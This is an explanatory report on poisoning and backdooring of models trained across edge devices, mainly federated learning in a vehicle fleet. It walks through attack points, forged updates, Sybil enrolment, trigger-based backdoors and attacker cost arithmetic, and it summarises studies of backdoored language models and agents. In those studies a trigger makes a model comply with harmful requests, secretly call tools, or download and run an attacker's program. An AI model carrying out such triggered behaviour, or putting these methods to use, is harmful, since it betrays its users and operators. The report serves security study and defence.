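# Data and model poisoning in AI systems that learn from many edge devices

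## How systems learn from edge devices, and what poisoning is

Many AI systems learn from data recorded by devices such as phones, vehicles, factory sensors, drones and hospital scanners. These are called edge devices because they sit at the outer edge of a network rather than in a data centre. A *node* is any such device or site that records data and may also train on it; the usual term in research papers is "client". Some systems copy the nodes' data to one place for training, while others leave the data where it is and have the nodes do the training.

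Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model while it is learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it broadly as any adversarial attack during the training stage. This excludes evasion, in which someone alters an input so that an uncorrupted model misreads it. If a sticker on a road sign fools a model, the attack is evasion unless someone deliberately taught the model to respond to that sticker, which is poisoning.

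The example used throughout is a carmaker that runs a fleet of vehicles with cameras and wants a shared model that recognises road signs. Each vehicle records images of signs and labels each one by what happens next, such as the driver braking to a halt.

### Three designs

In central training, the vehicles upload their images and the carmaker trains the model on the pooled collection. This uses bandwidth and reduces privacy, but the carmaker holds every example and can inspect, shuffle, relabel or delete it.

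In federated learning, each vehicle keeps its images, trains a copy of the model on its own computer, and sends back an *update*, a list of changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A *server* sends out the shared model and combines the updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed this in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data too private or too bulky to collect. The server never receives an image, by design, and this is also the defender's main difficulty. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues describe a fleet of unreliable devices with "private, uninspectable datasets" in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey that supplies much of the field's vocabulary.

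The remaining design either has no central server or places other servers between it and the vehicles. In the peer-to-peer version, each vehicle trains locally and then averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours. There is no single shared model at any given moment, but the vehicles' copies gradually converge. Someone still has to choose the model and the training method, as Avent and colleagues point out, so there is usually still some central authority. In the layered version, roadside units or regional servers combine the updates of nearby vehicles and pass one result upward, so the top server receives only combined updates. According to NIST, most research on forged updates assumes the plain federated design with one server.

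### One round of federated averaging

The server combines updates using a formula called its *aggregation rule*. The most widely used rule is still McMahan and colleagues' original, federated averaging, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). Training repeats the following round until an engineer stops it.

1. The server picks a random sample of vehicles from those that qualify. Phones typically qualify only when idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi; a parked car on a charger is the obvious equivalent.
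2. The server sends each chosen vehicle the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each vehicle trains on its own images. It takes a small batch $b$, computes how the model's error changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a little way downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ measures the error and $\eta$ sets the step size. It does this many times.
4. The vehicles send back their results. The server drops the stragglers and combines the rest, in some systems through secure aggregation, cryptography that shows it only the sum.
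5. The server changes the shared model accordingly and starts again.

The combination in step 4 is a weighted average. Let $S_t$ be the set of vehicles chosen in round $t$, $n_k$ the number of images on vehicle $k$, $n$ the total over the chosen vehicles, and $w^k_{t+1}$ the parameters that vehicle $k$ ends up with. Then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

Writing the update as $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ gives the same thing in a form that is handier for thinking about attacks:

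$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k.$$

Take a single parameter that stands at 0.50, and four vehicles with invented numbers:

| Vehicle | Images | Weight | Value after local training | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.54 | +0.04 | +0.004 |
| B | 200 | 0.2 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −0.004 |
| C | 300 | 0.3 | 0.52 | +0.02 | +0.006 |
| D | 400 | 0.4 | 0.51 | +0.01 | +0.004 |

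The last column sums to +0.010, so the parameter moves to 0.51. A real system does this for every parameter at once, and even a small keyboard model can have millions of parameters.

Averaging separately trained neural networks doesn't generally produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on 600 images each. The average of two models was bad when they had started from different random parameters, but it beat both models on the full training set when they had started from the same ones. So the averaging in step 4 works because the broadcast in step 2 gives every chosen node the same starting parameters. The broadcast also gives each of these nodes, honest or not, a full copy of the current model.

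In 2019, Avent and colleagues gave typical sizes of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent production example, in which Google trained a Japanese model for its Gboard phone keyboard over 38 days, with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. Each contributing phone took part in a little over two rounds on average, whereas some attacks in the literature assume that the same malicious node takes part in every round.

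### Uneven data, and two sizes of system

The vehicles do not see the same world. Researchers call this "non-IID" or "heterogeneous" data; *uneven data* is plainer. Avent and colleagues sort it into several forms, and a fleet would show all of them:

- Some signs exist only in some places. Kangaroo warnings are an Australian matter.
- Cameras differ, so the same street yields different pixels.
- The same sign looks different under snow.
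- The same image can deserve different labels, if two countries give one symbol two meanings.
- A taxi records far more than a car that leaves the garage on Sundays.

Availability adds further skew. Devices tend to qualify for training at night, local time, so the server receives updates from different time zones at different hours.

This unevenness is a security problem because an honest vehicle in an unusual place sends an unusual update. A server that rejects unusual updates will reject the one from northern Norway along with the attacker's. Avent and colleagues note that most experiments create unevenness by dividing an ordinary dataset by label, which reproduces only one item on the list above. A defence that works in these experiments may therefore not work on a real fleet.

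Systems also differ in what their nodes are. *Cross-device* learning runs over thousands to billions of small devices. The server usually has no lasting identifier for any of them, a device may take part once or never, and 5% or more drop out of a typical round. *Cross-silo* learning connects two to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, each with a known identity and nearly always online. Avent and colleagues judge that an attacker with one node may be insignificant in a cross-device system but may have enormous impact in a cross-silo one.

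*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical study of poisoning in production systems, dismisses forged updates between silos as impractical, because a bank that forges updates breaks a contract and an outsider who hacks the bank risks prison. It tests only the case where a silo's customers supply bad data, and finds that the best attacks of the time have no effect, even under plain averaging. The dismissal of forged updates is a judgement about how often anyone breaks into a bank or a hospital, and someone securing a particular consortium may not want to rely on it.

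The fleet falls between cross-device and cross-silo learning. It has as many participants as a cross-device system, but the carmaker knows each vehicle individually and can make it prove its identity, which a phone keyboard's server typically cannot do with phones. If five carmakers each trained a model on their own fleet and then pooled the models, that would be cross-silo.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

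*Data poisoning* corrupts the training examples or their labels while the training software runs as intended. For example, an attacker could put up altered signs along a commuter road. Every passing vehicle would record the signs, train on those recordings and send a correctly computed update, without the attacker touching any vehicle.

In *model poisoning*, the attacker forges the update directly instead of tampering with the training data. A car owner who has replaced the car's software, for example, can send the server any list of numbers.

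The four-vehicle example shows the difference in reach. Say bad images turn vehicle A's update from +0.04 into −0.06. Its weight is 0.1, so its contribution becomes −0.006, the column sums to zero, and the shared parameter stays at 0.50 where it should have moved to 0.51. That is a nuisance. Now let A forge. The other three contribute +0.006 between them, and A wants the parameter at 0.90, so it sends an update of +3.94. One tenth of that is 0.394, and the parameter lands on 0.90 exactly. The vehicle with the least data has dictated the result, because an average has no ceiling on what one member can add. (A can also lie about $n_k$. The server cannot count images it never receives, and if A claims 9,100 of them its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91.)

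An update of +3.94 is easy to spot among values of a few hundredths. Such cases can be handled by *robust aggregation*, a set of rules designed to limit what a minority of bad updates can do. Competent attackers send less conspicuous updates.

Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, because bad data produces a bad update, which an attacker could also forge directly. They conjectured that forging updates is provably more powerful, but knew of no formal result. They also expected that many more nodes could be vulnerable to data poisoning than to forged updates, especially in cross-device systems. For example, doctored road signs reach every car that passes them, while tampered software has to be installed on each car separately. Either attack could be the greater danger to a given system, so a threat assessment that covers only forged updates is incomplete.

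In central training, by contrast, a vehicle uploads images rather than model updates, so its owner can attack only by supplying bad data. The real-world poisoning cases that NIST describes are attacks of this kind. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in under a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal malware service until it misclassified the family. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, as a fleet does. None of these cases involved a federated system, but this is only mildly reassuring because the operator of a federated system can see so little.

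### Untargeted attacks and backdoors

An *untargeted attack* lowers the model's overall accuracy. In the fleet, compromised vehicles might label road signs at random, or multiply their honest updates by −1, until the shared model confuses signs everywhere. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because the aim is to make the model unusable, and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it.

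A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, the *trigger*. The attacker's vehicles label images of stop signs with a small yellow square on them as "speed limit 80" and train on them. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes the carmaker's accuracy tests, but the attacker can make it misread any stop sign by sticking a yellow square on it.

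A backdoor's trigger can be a naturally occurring feature rather than something the attacker adds. Avent and colleagues call these backdoors "semantic". For example, a model might classify all green cars as birds and every other car correctly. Avent and colleagues use "targeted attack" and "backdoor" interchangeably, whereas NIST reserves "targeted" for attacks that need no trigger and are aimed at a few particular inputs. A backdoor can also have the same effect as an untargeted attack, since a trigger that happens to be present in every test image ruins the model's overall performance.

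The usual measure of a backdoor is its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}.$$

If the carmaker photographs 200 stop signs with yellow squares and the model reads 184 of them as "speed limit 80", the attack success rate is 92%. This figure means little without the rate for a clean model on the same photographs, because clean models also make mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary images is also needed, to show whether the attack would have stayed hidden. The success rate does not apply to untargeted attacks, which are measured by the loss of accuracy.

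### Which uses are current

Keyboard prediction is the best documented use. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes federated training on users' own data as still critical for launching Gboard's small language models, even though synthetic text has given the models a better starting point. Daly and colleagues report a live test of a newly trained English model in 2026, with 3.5 million devices in each arm.

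The evidence for speech recognition is older. In 2019 Avent and colleagues listed Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the products in use. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) lists it again, citing a 2019 source, and Daly and colleagues mention Siri in the past tense, citing a 2021 source. It is unclear whether Siri still learns this way. Credit scoring is even harder to confirm. The closest financial example in Daly and colleagues is fraud detection across several banking partners.

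For organisations, Daly and colleagues also point to hospitals that train on medical records, and *From Pilots to Production* (2026) draws lessons from training a large language model across three US nuclear security laboratories. The evidence of production use in vehicles is weaker, because *Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, only lists collision avoidance and route optimisation as applications.

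Google's keyboard has moved away from the textbook design. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt their training data and upload it instead of computing updates. The data goes to trusted execution environments, sealed areas of server hardware whose contents the operator cannot read, and a published program trains the model there. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it revised in 2024, but by the definitions above it is closer to central training on data that nobody can look at. The change limits poisoning but does not prevent it. A phone with tampered software has no update to forge, and because it uploads before training starts, it cannot adjust its attack as the model develops. It can still upload any text its controller chooses, and only the program inside the sealed hardware can check for bad data.

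## Where an attacker can get in, compared with central training

An attacker could interfere with the fleet's learning at nine points: the scene in front of the camera, the sensor, the labels, the vehicle's storage, its training software, the network, the enrolment of vehicles, any local servers, and the central server. All but the vehicle's training software have a counterpart in central training. Control of that software lets an attacker forge updates.

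A federated operator is often less likely than a central one to notice an attacker, even when the attacker gets in the same way under both designs. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark study of poisoning attacks and defences, attributes this to how little the federated operator sees of the nodes' data and training.

### What the vehicle records

An attacker who interferes with the scene needs access to a road but not to a vehicle. *CIS-BA* (2025) tested this kind of trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead, on the video object detector YOLOv3. The attack success rate rose with the share of poisoned images in the training set and levelled off once that share passed 0.9%, while detection of ordinary scenes stayed stable. If success depends on the share rather than the number of poisoned images, an attacker would need 90,000 of them to reach 0.9% on a fleet that collects ten million images.

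An attacker who controls only the scene usually also needs the vehicles to label it wrongly. The fleet labels a sign by what the driver does next, so the attacker could put stop signs with yellow squares beside a fast road where no driver would stop for them. The cars would record the signs accurately but label them wrongly because the drivers didn't stop, then train on the result. ExecutiveGov, a US trade outlet, reports a similar military concern from West Point's Modern War Institute, that adversaries could manipulate how enemy vehicles look in the images that train a target-recognition system. Central training is just as vulnerable, because the same cars would upload the same images.

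To attack the sensor, someone has to reach the camera or its cable, or feed the camera false signals from nearby. A mechanic could stick a film over the lens, for example. Such attacks usually affect one vehicle at a time. Central training is vulnerable to the same attacks, although a carmaker that holds all the images might notice the same blemish in thousands of them.

The designs differ more in who labels the images. A central developer can pay people to do it, and an attacker then has to become or bribe one of them. In the federated fleet, no outsider sees the images, so the labels have to come from the vehicle or its driver. Anyone who drives the car can mislabel signs by braking at the wrong ones, which takes no technical skill.

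### What happens on the device

To write to the vehicle's storage, an attacker needs malware, a cable in the diagnostic port, or a supplier whose bad data the node accepts. The supplier route matters most in federated instruction tuning, where nodes jointly train a language model on example requests and answers, often from unverified third parties. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), poisoned examples made up less than 10% of the training data and were scattered across honest nodes, yet the attack success rate exceeded 85%. Defences that look for malicious nodes failed because there were none. *ProtegoFed* (2026) likewise found that the success rate rose quickly when only some nodes held poisoned data, at 10% of each affected node's examples. A central developer can buy the same bad dataset but can check it once for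 everyone, whereas each federated node obtains its own data.

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its analysis of data leakage that encryption protects data in storage and in transit, which leaves local training and the server's combining step as the main places to attack. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a thief, but less so if the attacker is the car's owner, because the car has to decrypt the images to train on them.

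An attacker needs full control of the device to change its training software, and a determined owner may well have that control. In *XFED* (2026), such an attacker has the node's own data and code and the shared model from every round, and can replace the honest update with another one, but has no access to the aggregation rule or to anything from other nodes. *XFED* describes these assumptions as restrictive, and its attack needs no coordination between compromised nodes. In central training, the same calculation runs in the carmaker's data centre, where changing it takes an insider or a break-in.

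*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) treats the local update as an attacker's only way into a federated model. This is true for attackers whose access goes no further than the node, because an altered sign, a bad label and a rewritten program all reach the shared model through the update. But the paper's account leaves out attacks on the systems between the node and the model.

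### Between the vehicle and the model

An attacker on the network needs a stolen key or a flaw in the encryption to alter an update sent to the server or the shared model sent back. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues include such man-in-the-middle attacks in their survey. Uploads to a central data store face the same risk, but federated learning sends traffic both ways in every round. Radio jamming requires no key. It cannot forge an update, but it can keep honest vehicles out of a round, which raises the attacker's share of the average.

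In a *Sybil attack*, one party enrols under many false identities, each posing as a separate node. The difficulty depends on what proof the server accepts at enrolment. If an installed app is enough, one computer can imitate thousands of phones. If the server requires a key sealed into a vehicle's hardware, the attacker needs roughly one vehicle for each false identity. Central systems that take contributions from the public have the same problem with fake accounts.

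Verifying participants' identities does not ensure that they act in good faith. DAIS's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning*, a summary of defence research by IBM, Princeton and others, concerns military coalitions, whose members presumably know one another. It still reports that an adversary can plant a targeted error in the shared model while staying hidden.

An attacker can gain more influence by controlling a local server, such as a roadside unit that combines updates from nearby cars, than by controlling any one car. If a unit serves 50 of the 1,000 vehicles in a round, and all have equal amounts of data, whoever controls it controls 5% of the weight in the average. Central training can also use regional upload servers, but each vehicle can sign its images, and the signatures remain valid after the server forwards them. A combined update is a new set of numbers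 that no vehicle has signed, so the vehicles' ordinary signatures cannot show whether the roadside unit combined their updates correctly.

In the peer-to-peer design, neighbouring vehicles take over the servers' role. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) poisoned the vehicles whose models had been most accurate by changing each of their labels with a probability between 25% and 100%. The errors spread over several hops to vehicles that had no direct contact with the poisoned ones. The paper notes as a limitation that a real attacker may not know in advance which vehicles to pick.

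An attacker who controls the central server can overwrite the model, change the aggregation rule, or alter the training program that the server sends to every node, without poisoning any data. Central training is also vulnerable to a server compromise, and its data is usually stored close by.

### Getting bad data into a central collection

Researchers studying central training long assumed that an attacker could change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this in practice.

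One way to poison a centrally trained model is through image collections such as LAION-400M, which consist of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images afresh, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain can choose which images later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of a similar collection, COYO-700M. They bought several domains, served no images from them, and counted over 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of cases, even though the attacker could not edit captions.

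The other way is to edit Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots that developers use as training text. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have entered 6.5% of English articles, though they expected rate limits and bans to reduce this in practice. They made no edits themselves, and their search of two image collections found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack.

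Both attacks exploit the gap between collecting or checking data and training on it. Developers can close much of that gap. Six of the image datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the image does. Checking hashes also means losing usable data. In one older collection, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, apparently mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot back for a day so that moderators' corrections could catch up. A carmaker training across a federated fleet cannot use these remedies directly, because it never has a checked collection to compare with.

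### How many documents a backdoor takes

An attacker has to get poisoned data into the training set, and enough of it to have an effect. Earlier studies expressed the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger training sets were safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that implication in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

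In one experiment, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document held a snippet of normal text, a trigger phrase, and then several hundred random tokens (fragments of words). The documents were meant to install a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked reliably at every model size, but 100 were too few at any size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

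The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the request was followed by a trigger. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Anthropic's own account of the study warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. Later experiments suggest that a roughly constant number often exists but that it varies a great deal with the task:

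- In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 fine-tuning examples were enough to make models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters answer "Sure" after a trigger word, with anything from 1,000 to 10,000 examples in the dataset.
- *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a tool secretly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000.
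- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, wanted an agent to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the initial training text and then put the models through clean fine-tuning. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the agent complied on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run.

Hu and colleagues did much better with 0.1% of the training text, which by their ratio is about 500,000 documents. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and vulnerability. In that study, a backdoor that steered the sentiment of answers took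 hold in models of 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

Untargeted attacks follow another rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text and measured $\Delta$, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. (Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.) They found approximately

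$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and the length of training. Under this law more clean data does dilute the damage. The number of poisoned documents is therefore a useful measure for many backdoors, and the share is the better one for a general loss of quality.

### Why 250 documents are not 250 nodes

An attack that takes 250 poisoned documents would not necessarily take 250 compromised phones or cars, because one device can contribute many pieces of data. The number of devices needed depends on the system.

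Consider the simplest kind of federated learning, in which each chosen vehicle takes a single training step over all its $n_k$ images. Its update is

$$\Delta_k = -\frac{\eta}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\nabla \ell_i(w_t),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on image $i$. The server multiplies this by the vehicle's weight, $n_k/n$, so $n_k$ cancels, and the shared model moves by

$$\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{all images}}\nabla \ell_i(w_t).$$

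This is the same step that central training would take on the pooled images. It doesn't depend on the number of vehicles, so 250 poisoned images have the same effect whether they are all on one car or spread across 250, provided every car holding them takes part in the round. Anthropic similarly notes that an attacker who can get one web page into the training data can simply make the page longer.

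Real systems depart from this simple case, and not all in the same direction:

- A document in a central training set normally reaches the model. A node's data may not: most of the phones available for Google's Japanese keyboard model never contributed anything.
- Some servers give every node equal weight, however much data it holds. Then 250 poisoned images on one car count as one car, and an attacker who wants more influence has to find more cars.
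- Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data one after another, because cramming more poison into each batch made each example less effective. If so, 250 cars in the same round may achieve less than a few cars in many rounds, since all the cars in a round start from the same parameters and work in parallel. Nobody in that study tested this on a federated system.
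- An attacker who forges the update needs no poisoned examples at all.

The experiments on central training also used language models with at least 600 million parameters, far larger than a typical phone keyboard model. Estimates of how many nodes an attacker needs therefore have to come from experiments on federated systems.

### The two designs side by side

The comparison below assumes a plain version of each design, with a single server in the federated one.

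| | Central training | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker submits | Examples and sometimes their labels | Examples, if the attacker controls only the data; any vector of numbers, if the attacker controls the training software |
| How often | Usually once, before training, and again when the developer refreshes the data | In every round for which the server selects the node |
| Sight of the model during training | None, unless the developer publishes it or suffers a breach | The current parameters, each time the node takes part; in every round, on *XFED*'s assumptions |
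| Limit on one contributor's weight | None by default; the developer can set one if it knows who supplied what | None under plain averaging; a cap or a robust aggregation rule can impose one |
| What a single breach reaches | At a contributor, its own examples; at the data store, everyone's | At a node, its own data and updates and a copy of the model; at the server, the model, the training program and any updates that secure aggregation does not hide |

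Together, the differences in the rows on timing and on sight of the model change the order in which the attacker and defender act. Anthropic calls data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. In federated training, a malicious node can wait for the current model, test a forged update on it, send the update, and adjust the next one if the server selects the node again. The defender has to accept or reject each update within the round, and may have no data to inspect afterwards.

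### Where central training is the weaker design

A storage break-in does more harm in central training than in federated training. The carmaker's data store holds the images from every vehicle, so one stolen password could expose where thousands of people have driven and let the thief relabel any stop sign in the collection. In the federated fleet, the thief would normally have to break into each car to read the same images. But updates carry traces of the data behind them. Wei and colleagues show that someone who holds an individual update can reconstruct some of the training images from it, most easily in the early rounds. An attacker who breaches the federated server can do this to any vehicle whose update the server receives unmasked.

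The effects of tampering with a data store can also last longer. Altered records enter every later training run until someone finds them. A breach of a federated server can ruin the current model but may leave the images on the vehicles intact, so engineers may still have clean data for retraining.

Central training on scraped data is also weak at enrolment, because scraping has no enrolment step. In 2023, anyone with $60 could have supplied images to LAION-400M's users, while someone attacking the fleet needs a car or at least a stretch of road. The weakness comes from scraping rather than from central training itself, so a carmaker that trains centrally but accepts only signed uploads from its own vehicles avoids it.

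Pooling data can also erase the record of where each example came from. A federated server that receives separate updates can limit each node's influence without knowing anything about that node's data, but a central developer can limit a contributor's influence only if records show who supplied each example. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommended checking the provenance of data when it is collected. A carmaker that follows this advice can cap each vehicle's share of the training set and still inspect the images. Knowing which car photographed a stop sign will not tell the carmaker who put the sign there.

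## How many nodes an attacker needs

The number of nodes an attacker needs depends on the attack and the aggregation rule. How many an attacker can get depends on the system, and researchers disagree widely about what is realistic. According to *Back to the Drawing Board*, published attacks assume control of up to 25% of nodes and published defences allow for up to 50%, when 0.1% or less would be realistic. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* treats 1% to 10% as realistic. The percentage assumed in an experiment strongly affects whether federated learning looks fragile or safe.

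### Estimating the attacker's share

An estimate of how many nodes an attacker needs should start from the number that train the targeted model, which may be far smaller than the installed base. Gboard has about a billion installations, but *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google trains separate models for different languages. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) estimates that individual training tasks had populations of 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones.

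The next step is to count the nodes the attacker could control, separately for each method of attack. If the attacker buys or hacks devices one at a time, the count is the budget divided by the cost per device. If the attacker hacks a software supplier, it is the number of nodes that run the supplier's code. If the attacker creates fake nodes, it is the number of identities the server will accept.

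Availability can then raise the attacker's share. The server draws only from nodes that qualify at that moment, and an attacker can keep every node plugged in and online. Let $N$ be the number of nodes, $m$ the number the attacker controls, and $a$ the fraction of honest nodes that qualify at a given time. If the attacker's nodes always qualify, their share of the pool is

$$s = \frac{m}{m + a(N-m)}.$$

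An attacker with 100 cars in a fleet of a million controls 0.01% of the fleet. If only a tenth of the honest cars are parked on a charger, those 100 cars make up 0.1% of the pool.

### The 0.1% and 0.01% ceilings

*Back to the Drawing Board*, by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, estimates that an attacker on a cross-device system could poison the data on at most 0.1% of nodes, or forge updates from at most 0.01%. The limit for forgery is lower because the attacker has to break into each device. Both numbers are expert judgement, drawn from surveys and from discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop in 2020.

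The argument for the ceilings is mostly about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent an existing network of hacked devices (a botnet), or build one by hijacking a popular app. The botnet then has to evade malware scanners and Android's integrity checks. The attacker may also need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the training software changes. The researchers argue that anyone with these resources could make more money from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware.

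This last point is persuasive about criminals who want money, but less so about a competitor or a hostile state. The same researchers suggest elsewhere in the paper that a competitor might profit from quietly making a service a few points less accurate.

The cost is also very different when the population includes only the devices that train one model. The table applies the ceilings to a service with a billion installations and to the smallest and largest Gboard tasks, at $25 a phone.

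| Nodes training the model | 0.1% (bad data) | 0.01% (forged updates) | Hardware cost of the 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| 16.6 million | 16,600 | 1,660 | $41,500 |
| 0.8 million | 800 | 80 | $2,000 |

For a small language, the 80 phones would fit on a shelf, and their price hardly matters. The difficulty of defeating Android's checks and reverse-engineering the training software protects the model. Most of that engineering work is the same for 80 phones as for 1,660.

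### What those shares did to accuracy

The researchers simulated untargeted attacks on three tasks: recognising handwritten characters (FEMNIST), recognising objects in small photographs (CIFAR10), and classifying shoppers by their purchases (Purchase). The server combined updates by plain averaging. These are the accuracies that the paper's introduction reports:

| Task | Simulated nodes | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of nodes | Forged updates from 0.01% |
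|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, which overstates the result given a ten-point loss on FEMNIST. Its results section gives different figures for the same task, a loss of about 2 points from forged updates and about 5 from bad data, so at least one set of figures is wrong. With any of three robust aggregation rules, the loss was at most about 1 point at these shares.

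The bad-data results apply to an attacker with a great deal of bad data. Each poisoned node held 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest node held around 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR10. When the researchers limited each poisoned node to 1,000 times as much data as the average honest node, the damage on those two tasks was negligible even with 1% of nodes poisoned. They recommend capping how much data each node may contribute, which requires few resources, but the server would need some way to enforce the cap on a node that misreports its data.

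The forged-update results are harder to interpret. On CIFAR10, 0.01% of the simulated nodes is a tenth of a node, and on Purchase it is half a node, so the simulation cannot have compromised exactly that share. The researchers also scored each run by the model's best accuracy in any round. An operator who ships the final model doesn't get that accuracy if an attacker ruins the model near the end.

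In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) object on similar grounds. They argue that security should be judged by the worst case, because a single compromised node can do serious damage if the server selects it late in training. An operator can partly address this, at least for untargeted attacks, by testing every round's model on trusted data and keeping the best one.

These accuracies do not measure whether a backdoor was planted. *Back to the Drawing Board* describes an earlier attack in which one malicious node made a model built by plain averaging misclassify a chosen example every time. The ceilings still suggest how many nodes an attacker might hold, but the small losses of accuracy do not rule out a backdoor planted by so few nodes.

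### How often the server draws a compromised node

The explanation that *Back to the Drawing Board* offers for its results is that the server draws so few nodes in each round that it usually draws no compromised ones. If the server draws $n$ of $N$ nodes at random and the attacker controls $m$ of them, the chance of drawing at least one compromised node is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

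The fraction of rounds with no compromised node is the number of all-honest draws divided by the number of possible draws. With 100 nodes, 10 drawn per round and 10 compromised, it is 0.33, so the server draws at least one compromised node in about 67% of rounds. The probability that this happens in five given consecutive rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. An attacker would wait about 19 rounds on average for such a run.

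*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* gives a far smaller figure for five successive rounds, $0.1^5$ or 0.001%, and calls such an attack almost impossible. That figure is correct for one particular node, which has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn each round, but not for a group whose members can take turns. Even for a single node, it covers only five rounds fixed in advance. Over 3,000 rounds, the chance that the server draws that node five times in a row at some point is nearly 3%.

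The same paper asks how many of the 100 nodes an attacker must control to have at least four among the ten drawn, with 99% probability. Its answer, 71, assumes that the server can draw the same node twice in one round. If every draw takes a different node, 69 are enough:

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{69}{k}\binom{31}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.991.$$

With 68 compromised nodes the probability is 98.9%. The correction is small. The requirement of four nodes in the round matters much more, since an attack that works with one needs only 36 compromised nodes to reach 99%. Few attackers need 99%, and one who is content to get a node into two rounds out of three needs 10.

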